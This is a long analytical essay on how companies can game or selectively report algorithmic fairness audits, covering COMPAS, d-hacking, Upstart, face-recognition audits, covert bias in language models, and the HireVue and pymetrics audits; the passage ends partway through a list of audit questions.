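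Suppose two groups of 600 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and the program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both. In the first group, 300 people reoffend, and the program labels 195 of them high risk. For the label to be right 60 percent of the time, the program must also give it to 130 of the 300 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.43. In the second group, 180 people reoffend and the program labels 117 of them high risk, so it must also label 78 of the other 420, a false positive rate of 0.19. While the base rates differ, the two groups can have the same PPV, FNR and false positive rate only if the program never labels anyone high risk by mistake.

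Equalizing the error rates would make a high-risk label less reliable for one group than for the other. If both groups had a false positive rate of 0.30 and a false negative rate of 0.35, the label would be right 68 percent of the time in the first group and 48 percent in the second. A judge who treated the label the same way in both groups would be too harsh on the second or too lenient with the first.

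Different people also care about different metrics. A judge wants to know how often a high-risk label is right. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that things look very different to defendants, particularly those the program wrongly marks as future criminals. Chouldechova shows how such errors can lead to unequal penalties. If a high-risk label always adds the same amount to a penalty, then among people who will not reoffend, the average gap between the two groups is that amount times the difference in false positive rates. At Broward County's rates, a label that added six months would add about 1.3 months more, on average, to the penalties of Black defendants who did not reoffend than to those of white defendants who did not.

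According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders in the data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error distorts predictive values, on which Northpointe based its defence, but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates. The mathematical conflict between these metrics remains, because it arises whenever base rates differ.

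Someone therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more, and the decision will favour one side's account of the results. Choosing a metric is not in itself gaming, even if it benefits the company that chooses it.

### Reporting only the convenient result

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, call the COMPAS dispute arguably the most famous case of "fairness hacking", their term for selective reporting that hides unfairness, though they add that nobody can say either side did this intentionally. The label fits badly, because both sides argued publicly for metrics that have respectable rationales. A company that calculates a dozen metrics and publishes only the one it passes would be a much better example.

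They distinguish two kinds of fairness hacking. The *intra-metric* kind keeps one metric and changes which personal characteristics the analysis includes. Testing a perfectly fair system on enough characteristics will probably produce at least one false alarm, as with the many ratios in a New York audit. A critic could publish only that alarm, while a company could drop the characteristic that looks bad.

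The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are more tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted chance of a false alarm, usually 5 percent, by the number of tests. Meding and Hagendorff applied it to a model that predicts how much medical care people will use, tested on 134 characteristics from a US health survey. On one metric, the share of heavy users of care that the model correctly identified, racial groups differed by 12.1 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from 0.3 to 23.8 points. After correction for 134 tests, the interval included zero, so the difference was no longer statistically significant.

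A company can game this remedy too. It could make the racial gap disappear by adding 133 characteristics that nobody had asked about and then correcting for all of them, though nobody is known to have done this. Meding and Hagendorff's advice to choose the characteristics before looking at the data would prevent this tactic, provided an outsider can check what the company chose and when.

*Inter-metric* fairness hacking keeps the characteristic and changes the metric. In the same health data, 4 of 12 metrics indicated bias against white people and 8 indicated bias against Black people. Several of the metrics are closely related, so they can't be counted as independent evidence, but an engineer could choose among them to argue for either conclusion. More data would not prevent this, since the metrics measure different things.

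Meding and Hagendorff want developers to justify a metric in advance, perhaps by registering it with a neutral party. They are less sure about publishing results for every metric, which could leave readers with many contradictory results. Publishing them all seems the safer rule for a company auditing itself, so long as it also says which metric it chose beforehand. New York's law removes the choice of metric by prescribing the impact ratio, whereas frontier developers still have considerable freedom to choose which safety results they report.

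### Picking the model that looks fairest

Even when the metric is fixed, a company can still choose among models. Training involves chance, for example in how the developer splits records between training and testing. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, repeatedly trained models on public data about credit, jobs and mortgages. The gap between the highest and lowest disparity was often about 20 percentage points, while accuracy almost always varied by less than five. A company may therefore be able to reduce a disparity with little loss of accuracy by training many models and keeping the fairest.

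A model may look fairest in a test only by chance. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) named this problem after p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. D-hacking means picking, on purpose or not, the model or data split that looks fairest in a sample, when that fairness does not hold up in actual use.

They demonstrated it with mortgage data from the Boston area, measuring disparity as the difference between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions. They used a tool designed to reduce this disparity to train four types of model on ten random splits of the data. In a separate experiment, they trained and tested models on data from Suffolk County, which contains Boston, and then applied them to a more rural area nearby.

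| Type of model | Average disparity over ten splits | Disparity on one chosen split | Disparity in Suffolk County | Disparity in the rural area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 30.6% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair of the four models on average, but on the split where it did best, it looked fairer than the other three. A company that published only that split could present its least fair model as its fairest. Readers could not have detected this from the model's accuracy, which was 92.6 percent on that split and 92.3 percent on average.

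In the first experiment, each split produced a newly trained model, so the one with a disparity of 6.7 percent may really have been fairer than the others. Black and colleagues did not test that model on new applicants, so their result does not show how much of its apparent improvement was luck. It does show that one split is an unreliable way to judge a *type* of model.

The second experiment did use new applicants, but they came from a different population. Logistic regression had the largest disparity in Suffolk County, so nobody would have chosen it as the fairest model. But it would have met a 10 percent limit there and then exceeded it by 20 points in the rural area. The random forest looked slightly fairer than the other models in Suffolk County, but the support vector machine was the fairest in the rural area. A company that sells one model to lenders in many places could choose a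 favourable test area, or just use the data it has. Black and colleagues found no company that had hacked its results this way, so deliberate d-hacking remains only a possibility.

### The best of ten equally fair models

Choosing the model with the smallest measured disparity makes it look fairer than it is, even if every candidate is equally fair. Suppose a lender trains ten models, each with a true disparity of 10 percentage points, and tests them on 500 men and 500 women. If each model approves about half the applicants, chance will typically move its measured disparity up or down by about 3.2 points, which is the standard deviation of the noise, σ.

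If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten measurements will on average be about 1.54σ below the truth. Here that is 4.9 points, so the winning model appears to have a disparity of about 5 instead of 10. The expected error grows slowly with the number of models:

| Models tested | How much better the best one looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
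| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

With a hundred models to choose from, the lender could report a disparity of about 2 points without improving anything. Each measurement would be genuine, and the lender might believe the result.

A lender often tests all its models on the same applicants, so the errors in their measured disparities tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.75, the effect is half as large. Some models may also be fairer than others. If true disparities vary as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Searching for a fairer model is therefore still worthwhile, but the winner's measured disparity is too low.

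The simplest fix is to test the chosen model on applicants who played no part in choosing it. The new figure will be correct on average. Black and colleagues propose that companies record every analysis they ran before settling on a model, so that a reader can see whether a figure was the only result or the best of a hundred. They also suggest that regulators keep a confidential test set. A company that could submit models repeatedly would eventually fit them even to a hidden test, so the regulator would have to refresh the data.

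### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

An organization can follow much of this advice and still end up with a model whose fairness does not last. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications that deserved closer investigation for fraud. An early version wrongly flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones. The city reweighted its training data, and the measured bias against non-Dutch applicants largely disappeared.

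Amsterdam then tried the model on real applications in 2023. The model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The city abandoned the project.

An outsider who saw only the figures from before the pilot could not have told Amsterdam from a d-hacker. Both would have a biased first model, a correction, a good test result and a disparity in use. But the city then checked the model in use, stopped when the results were bad and gave the journalists access to its work, which is strong evidence of good faith. A company that never runs a pilot avoids this embarrassment, so its published record looks cleaner.

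### Upstart and the less discriminatory alternative

A plaintiff can win a disparate-impact case by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning one that is equally effective but has less disparate impact, so companies have a reason to search for fairer models. The law does not specify how much accuracy a company must give up for a fairer model. If it need not give up any, a company can search diligently and still reject every fairer model that is less accurate.

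Upstart, an online lending platform that predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, had this argument with its monitor. In December 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. The firm's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes how the monitor found a disparity in approvals for Black applicants and identified an alternative model that would have reduced it. Upstart had meanwhile updated its model, so instead of recommending that alternative, the monitor recommended a method for judging future ones.

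The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how to compare the accuracy of two models. Suppose the existing model scores 80 on some measure of accuracy, with an uncertainty range from 79 to 81, and a fairer model scores 79.5. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score is inside the range. Upstart would estimate the difference between the two scores directly. Because both models are scored on the same applicants, that estimate might be precise, say 0.3 to 0.7 points, and Upstart would then reject the fairer model as less accurate.

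Upstart's method is better for detecting whether accuracy falls, but it does not show whether the fall matters to the business, which is the point of the legal test. The monitor's range is also an imperfect guide to that, because such a range normally narrows as a company collects more data. The same half-point loss could therefore be acceptable one year and unacceptable the next.

Relman Colfax describes a third approach that avoids both problems. Some lenders let a model's performance fall by a fixed amount, such as 5 percent, before they consider it necessary to rebuild the model, and they accept the same loss from a fairer alternative. Because the lender chose that tolerance for ordinary business reasons, it has less room to become strict only when fairness is at stake. Upstart replied that it differs from a traditional bank because it depends on outside lenders and investors who are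 highly sensitive to accuracy.

The monitor's tests partly support that argument. One alternative model performed almost identically to the existing model at predicting default alone, and the monitor expected direct economic gains for Upstart. But Upstart's model also predicts early repayment, and the monitor saw possible costs for the lenders and investors, which could hurt Upstart.

The monitor warned that if an alternative must equal the existing model's accuracy, companies will rarely if ever adopt one, and even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Developers tune the existing model to score well on the chosen measure, so most alternatives will score slightly worse. The monitor conceded that a court could adopt a stricter standard than its own. Upstart said in its announcement that it had offered its own alternative, which could substantially reduce approval disparities.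 The monitor did not validate this claim.

Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio falls below 0.90. The monitor wanted Upstart to use its newest method for reducing such disparities at that threshold too, but Upstart planned to use it only below 0.80, citing operating costs. None of this is evidence of deliberate gaming. Upstart gave the monitor unusual access and stated its disagreement openly. The best evidence of whether the testing is only for show would be how often Upstart's stricter test leads it to adopt a fairer model, which is unknown.

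Lenders can sometimes find a fairer model even under a strict accuracy standard. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) required an alternative to do at least as well as the existing model on both false positives and false negatives, and still found fairer models on real consumer-finance data. Their method searches all linear models, which add up weighted facts about an applicant. It either finds an alternative or proves that no linear model qualifies on that data. Such a proof is much better evidence than a company's word that it looked and found nothing, but it does not cover more complex models like Upstart's.

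### How long to search

Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop these searches. They are responding to sceptics who object that a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be fairer. The company first decides how large a reduction in disparity would justify training one more model. After each model, it calculates an upper limit on the expected improvement from the next one, and it stops when that limit falls below its threshold.

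In the basic version, the limit is the lowest disparity so far multiplied by an upper bound on the chance that the next model beats it. With *t* models trained and an allowed failure probability α, that bound is:

1 − ((t−1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t−1))

Suppose a company has trained 100 models, the best has a disparity of 5 percentage points, and α is 0.05. The bound on the probability that the next model has a lower disparity is then about 7.4 percent. Since that model cannot reduce the disparity by more than 5 points, the expected improvement is at most 0.37 points. The guarantee holds even if the company checks the results after each model before deciding whether to train another, which would invalidate many ordinary statistical tests.

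In the experiments, the actual gain per additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases fewer than 10 were enough. Training a model cost about $0.00004, so expense would hardly have justified stopping after two. Commercial models use far more data and cost more to train, and they may also vary less, which would reduce the benefit of retraining. Hays and colleagues point out that a regulator can also apply the method in reverse and estimate, from the point at which a company stopped, how little it must have valued a further reduction, which could expose a token search.

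The guarantee applies only to the training procedure the company chose. If that procedure uses a biased set of variables, the search can end properly without trying a better set. Hays and colleagues therefore present it as one part of a wider search.

Measured results are also an unreliable basis for a lawsuit. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes an absurd rule that approves the people in a lender's old data who repaid, rejects those who did not, and approves everyone who applied later. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and shows no disparity on the new data. A plaintiff could therefore d-hack as easily as a company, and by the time of a trial both sides may have seen all the available data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must judge whether an alternative is likely to work on future applicants, partly by asking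 whether it is unreasonably complex.

The stopping rule does not solve this problem either, because it limits what further searching would gain without establishing that the chosen model is as fair as it looks. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that with little data, the model that performs best in the sample could do much worse outside it. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate for a thorough search that ended with a model that looked fair only by chance, and it would need to test the model on new applicants to find out.

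## Repairing only what the audit tests

A model can do well on new applicants and still be unfair on a task or to a group that nobody tested. The risk is greatest after an audit finds a fault. The company can fix either that specific fault or the wider problem behind it, and repeating the same test may not show which it fixed. The best-documented example began in 2017 with software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph.

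### Gender Shades and the companies it named

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. The services mislabelled between 6 and 12 percent of all the portraits, but the errors fell mostly on one group:

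| Error rate, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained this, because the Nordic portraits tended to be sharper. They looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of comparable quality and included both skin groups. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

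The companies received the results in December 2017, and all three released new versions within about six months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each company's error rates for its best and worst groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
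|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

Publicity is by far the most likely cause of the improvements. The three named companies improved most for the group that the audit had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. But this was not a controlled experiment, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too.

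IBM reported that its repaired software had an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. IBM had counted only answers that the software gave with at least 99 percent confidence. In 2017 the software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so this rule probably removed many of its mistakes about them. IBM's figure is fair only for customers who discard answers below 99 percent confidence.

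Amazon had a similar dispute with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which reported that Amazon's software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts that Amazon objected because the ACLU had not used the recommended 99 percent threshold. The ACLU replied that it had used the default of 80 percent. Vecchione and colleagues want auditors to test systems as people use them, which favours the ACLU unless Amazon could show that its customers changed the default.

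### Testing the repair on other tasks

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, asked whether the improvement extended to other things the same companies sold. They chose 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, with 20 photographs of each person. In October 2019 they used these to test Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had included. The gaps in accuracy between the best and worst groups, again in percentage points, were:

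| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing sex | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age, within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Each group has 400 photographs, and Microsoft's gap for sex comes from a single one. Its gap for age is more than a hundred times as large, and darker-skinned women again had the worst results. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public.

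The table fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Nobody had measured the age gap before the first audit, so Microsoft might have narrowed it from an even larger one. Age is also harder to guess than sex, and the four groups differed in age, with lighter-skinned women averaging 32 and darker-skinned women 37. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that age itself may account for some of the disparities. Clarifai also fits the explanation poorly, since it had never been audited but had a smaller age gap. That may be partly because it did badly for everyone, with an overall accuracy of 55 percent.

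Later tests gave mixed results. *Two-Face* (2021) audited Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ using other photographs and deliberately degraded versions of them. Microsoft performed best. At guessing sex, Face++ had a disparity of 21 percentage points against Black women, compared with 3.6 points on the parliamentary portraits in 2018. This is the best evidence of a narrow repair, because the company, task and group were the same and the photographs were new, although Face++ may also have changed its software in the meantime. On degraded images, the disparities at Amazon and Face++ grew by more than 60 points in the worst case.

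Software can also make errors on different groups under different conditions. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) examines software that only has to find a face in a degraded image. On one set of images, the software did worse on masculine-presenting people than on feminine-presenting people, and the disparity was largest among those over 65. An auditor who looked only for errors on darker-skinned women would have missed this.

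These figures describe products as they were between 2017 and 2021. IBM left the market in 2020, and the results are not evidence of how any company's current products perform.

### The case that the audits worked

On a more hopeful reading of this history, public audits with no legal force got large companies to fix a serious fault within months. On the same portraits, Face++ went from mislabelling about 345 of every 1,000 darker-skinned women to about 41. The error rate for lighter-skinned men did not rise at any of the three companies, so none of them narrowed the gap by making results worse for that group. Microsoft's repair held up on two sets of new photographs. Amazon had a gap of 31 points when Raji and Buolamwini named it, and almost none on the celebrity photographs later in 2019.

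I think this reading is right about the task the auditors tested. An honest engineer would also start with the reported fault, and nobody has shown that any of these companies deliberately stopped there. A narrow repair would be deceptive if a company knew that its other products had the same problem and presented the repair as proof that those products were fair.

It is less clear how much harm the repair prevented. Raji and colleagues argue that labelling people's sex can do harm even when the label is accurate, for instance by reinforcing stereotypes. They also cite a case in which face software locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts, which a benchmark with two sexes and two skin groups was not built to detect. They conclude that a bad audit result is a good reason to halt a product, but that passing can't justify a release. That seems right for an audit with such a narrow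 scope.

### Removing gender from word embeddings

In language software, researchers have been able to look inside a repair. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words people use in similar ways lie close together. Embeddings trained on ordinary text pick up stereotypes, and researchers commonly measured a word's gender bias by its position along the line from "she" to "he":

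bias(w) = w · (he − she)

A positive value means that the word *w* leans towards "he". One debiasing method sets this value to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". A word like "nurse" then passes the test perfectly, because the method removes exactly what the test measures.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the bias remains after this repair. Suppose each word has two coordinates, the first for gender and the second for how often it appears near words about caring. "Nurse" is at (−0.5, 0.8), "receptionist" at (−0.4, 0.7) and "captain" at (0.5, −0.6). Setting the first coordinate to zero makes all three neutral by the official measure, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". Software that learns to avoid either "nurse" or "receptionist" will tend to avoid the other.

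Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so Gonen and Goldberg tested for this indirectly. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" before the repair and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she". A program then sorted these words' repaired vectors into two clusters by position alone. The clusters matched the words' original gender 92.5 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. With a second debiasing method, which worked during training, the match was 85.6 percent. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 repaired words to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. It was right 89 percent of the time for the first method and 97 percent for the second.

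These experiments show that a résumé screener could still pick up the stereotypes, but they did not test whether any hiring tool did. The academics who invented the methods published how they worked, and this looks like a good-faith failure. They had treated a useful indicator of bias as if it captured all of the bias.

### Overt and covert bias in language models

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, which discourages openly prejudiced answers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training also removed prejudice that was not openly stated. They gave 12 models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the person who wrote them. Some texts were matched in meaning and differed only in dialect ("they be feelin too real" and "they feel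 too real"). The prompts never mentioned race.

The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted those speakers 68.7 percent of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1 percent of the time. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of African American English speakers and 22.8 percent of standard English speakers. No court decides cases this way, so these numbers measure the models' prejudice, not its effect on real defendants.

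To see what human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They scored the adjectives each model associated with a group from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change was large, and the second was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison is imperfect because two models can differ in other ways. Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that common training sets for human feedback contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally, and the usual evaluations did not test for it. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that such training can even increase hidden bias by making models less aware of race.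 Hofmann and colleagues' data don't show an increase, only a widening gap between what the model states openly and what it associates with the dialect.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split. When questions lacked the information needed for an answer and so invited a stereotype, GPT-4 correctly declined to guess 98 percent of the time. The researchers then gave eight models lists of words and asked each model to write one of two names or groups beside every word. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones.

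The score for this test runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no bias. In another run, GPT-4 paired seven school subjects with "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven with "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

Some items in the word game may not measure racial bias, because the game forces the model to choose and "black" and "dark" have unpleasant meanings unrelated to race. This objection applies less to the researchers' second test, in which the models made decisions about people. GPT-4 tended to suggest the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that the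 bias was weaker when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. Hiring software often ranks applicants against each other, so an audit that presents them individually could miss bias that affects the rankings.

### Newer models and agents

Many newer models reason before they answer, which means that they first write out intermediate steps. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word test on 15 stereotypes with and without this step:

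| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Hidden bias can therefore be repaired, at least in two of these families. (For GPT, the researchers had to compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3.) But the repair looks selective. Bias dropped most for the link between race and guilt, followed by the one between gender and careers, both of which are notorious. It barely dropped for skin tone or body weight, and didn't drop for associations unrelated to social groups. Developers may have trained the models to recognize famous stereotypes, and reasoning then gives the models a chance to do so. Apsel and Jones also point out that words like "dark" and "thin" have innocent uses, which could explain the same pattern.

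Fewer studies have covered transgender people. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports on seven models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. None showed bias when asked directly, but in the word test they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tested everyday choices rather than words. They had GPT-5.4 play characters who differed in race, gender or politics, and gave them the same decision, such as whether to reserve a childcare place through an online portal or by text message. They collected 506 scenarios in which the groups chose differently. For example, Native American and Pacific Islander characters took the formal option 40 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for white, Black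 and Asian characters.

The researchers were searching for such cases and could try each combination of activity and characteristic up to four times, so 506 is not an estimate of how common the bias is. Chance alone can't explain that many cases, though, because with 804 combinations and a 5 percent false-alarm rate per attempt, an unbiased model should produce about 150 at most. A more important limit is that the model was imitating people and might not treat real users this way.

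Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 people which cases most deserved review. Some objected to one stereotype and accepted another because it seemed realistic. If companies repair what the public complains about, they could fix the most widely believed stereotypes last.

### Telling a narrow repair from a general one

An auditor can tell a narrow repair from a broad one by measuring something the company was not asked to fix, both before and after the repair. Suppose software has a 30-point gap at guessing sex and another 30-point gap at guessing age, and the auditor publishes only the first. A year later the gap for sex is 2 points. If the gap for age is still 28, the repair was narrow, and if it has fallen to 8, most of the improvement carried over. *Saving Face* measured age only after the repair, so it can't show which kind of repair Microsoft made.

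The same comparison works for groups. After a repair for darker-skinned women, an auditor could test the software on older people or transgender people. After a repair for racial stereotypes, the auditor could test how it treats speakers of a stigmatized dialect. A general repair should plausibly help on the new test, because software that still fails at an unrelated task may just be bad at that task.

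A company can also prepare for a test it knows in advance, just as a developer can train a model toward its safety tests. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the companies the parliamentary portraits before the 2018 retest, but the published paper contained enough information to reassemble them. The celebrity photographs came from a public collection that anyone could use for training. But secrecy makes repair harder, since a company can't fix a fault that nobody describes to it. An auditor could publish half of the test cases in enough detail to guide the repair and keep the other half secret. If the company then did much better on the published half, that would be good evidence that it had tuned its software to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

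## Who pays the auditor and who describes the result

*Gender Shades* could choose its own questions and publish its own answers because the companies it tested were not clients. Most commercial auditors have less freedom. The company picks the auditor, agrees on the question, decides what data and code to hand over, pays for the audit and usually writes the announcement. The public can therefore get a false impression even if the auditor is honest.

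Suppose a vendor sells ten hiring tests, one of which disadvantages women. It hires an auditor to examine one of the other nine. The auditor accurately reports finding no bias in that test, and the vendor announces that an independent audit found no bias in its hiring tests. Critics call this *audit washing*, which means using an audit to make a system look more trustworthy than the audit showed.

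A company could also shop for a favourable opinion by secretly hiring several auditors and publishing only a clean report. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that nondisclosure agreements cover almost all audit reports. If five auditors each have an independent 70 percent chance of noticing a problem, the company has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one clean report. Gerchick and colleagues mention this risk, but no company is known to have done this with a bias audit.

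Auditors describe more ordinary pressures. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits because the companies insisted on reviewing them before publication. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, most often lost work because lawyers feared that an audit would find a problem their client couldn't fix and could no longer plausibly deny knowing about. Companies that do commission audits may therefore be the ones that expect good results.

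### HireVue's announcement

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates' recorded interviews and their performance in games. It told Fortune (2019) that it was choosing an independent auditor. It hired ORCAA, which did the audit in April and May 2020. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit covered one use of one product: ready-made tests for people early in their careers, including students. The software ranked candidates by their scores on eight qualities, such as adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

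ORCAA disclosed that its audit was not comprehensive and left out the tests HireVue builds for individual clients. It said the audited use was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", partly because ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. It also said it had taken HireVue's word about which fixes HireVue had made.

When HireVue (2021) announced the results that January, it named the audited use and called it "representative", but left out these caveats. In its report about the ready-made tests, ORCAA had written that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue quoted the sentence but replaced "the" with its own name in brackets, so the sentence seemed to be about HireVue's assessments in general. Several publications accused the company of mischaracterizing the audit.

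Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, replied in The Markup that the company had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. If so, the narrow scope is not a sign that HireVue was hiding anything. Zuloaga also said that the audited use overlapped substantially with the tests most candidates take, which is hard to reconcile with ORCAA's caveat.

The phrase "work as advertised" also suggests more testing than ORCAA did. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organizations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and it reviewed HireVue's documents. It did not examine the code or the training data, although Zuloaga said HireVue had not restricted ORCAA's access. ORCAA's report describes only HireVue's own statistical tests for bias and gives no selection rates for real candidates, so readers can't calculate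 impact ratios from it.

The audit did prompt HireVue to fix one disparity. HireVue had been sending about 5 percent of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little usable speech. The rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue started scoring these answers with software, which closed the gap in how often candidates went to a human reviewer. ORCAA does not report whether the software scored these candidates higher or lower than a person would have, which probably matters more to them than who does the scoring.

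Anyone who wanted to check the announcement had to sign a legal agreement before reading the report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. On the auditor's own website, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) directed visitors to HireVue for the report. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

HireVue had the caveats when it wrote the announcement and chose to leave them out. Whether it meant to mislead anyone is unknown. Companies routinely omit caveats from press releases, and this release linked to the full report. ORCAA may also have had a reason to be kind to HireVue. It ended its report by praising HireVue for caring about fairness, and HireVue announced that the two would keep working together. Two years later, when HireVue (2023) announced that it had engaged DCI Consulting Group for an audit under New York's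 law, it claimed to lead the industry in fair hiring.

### The pymetrics audit

The startup pymetrics recommends job applicants based on how they play a set of online games. It trains a separate model for each client, using the client's successful employees as examples. It promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule before anyone used it, and in 2020 it paid researchers at Northeastern University to check this promise.

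*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes how Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues tried to stay independent while auditing pymetrics. They worried that taking money would raise doubts about their objectivity, but that working for free would set a standard few other auditors could afford. They settled on a grant to the university, which pymetrics paid in full before seeing any findings. They kept the final say over the text and could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix the problems. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson posted the contract and budget online, along with an agreement not to take a job with any of pymetrics' competitors.

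Within a scope agreed with pymetrics, the researchers chose five questions:

- Did the code calculate the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Did the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated data?
- Could an employee's mistake or misconduct do the same?
- Did the way pymetrics prepared its data distort the test?

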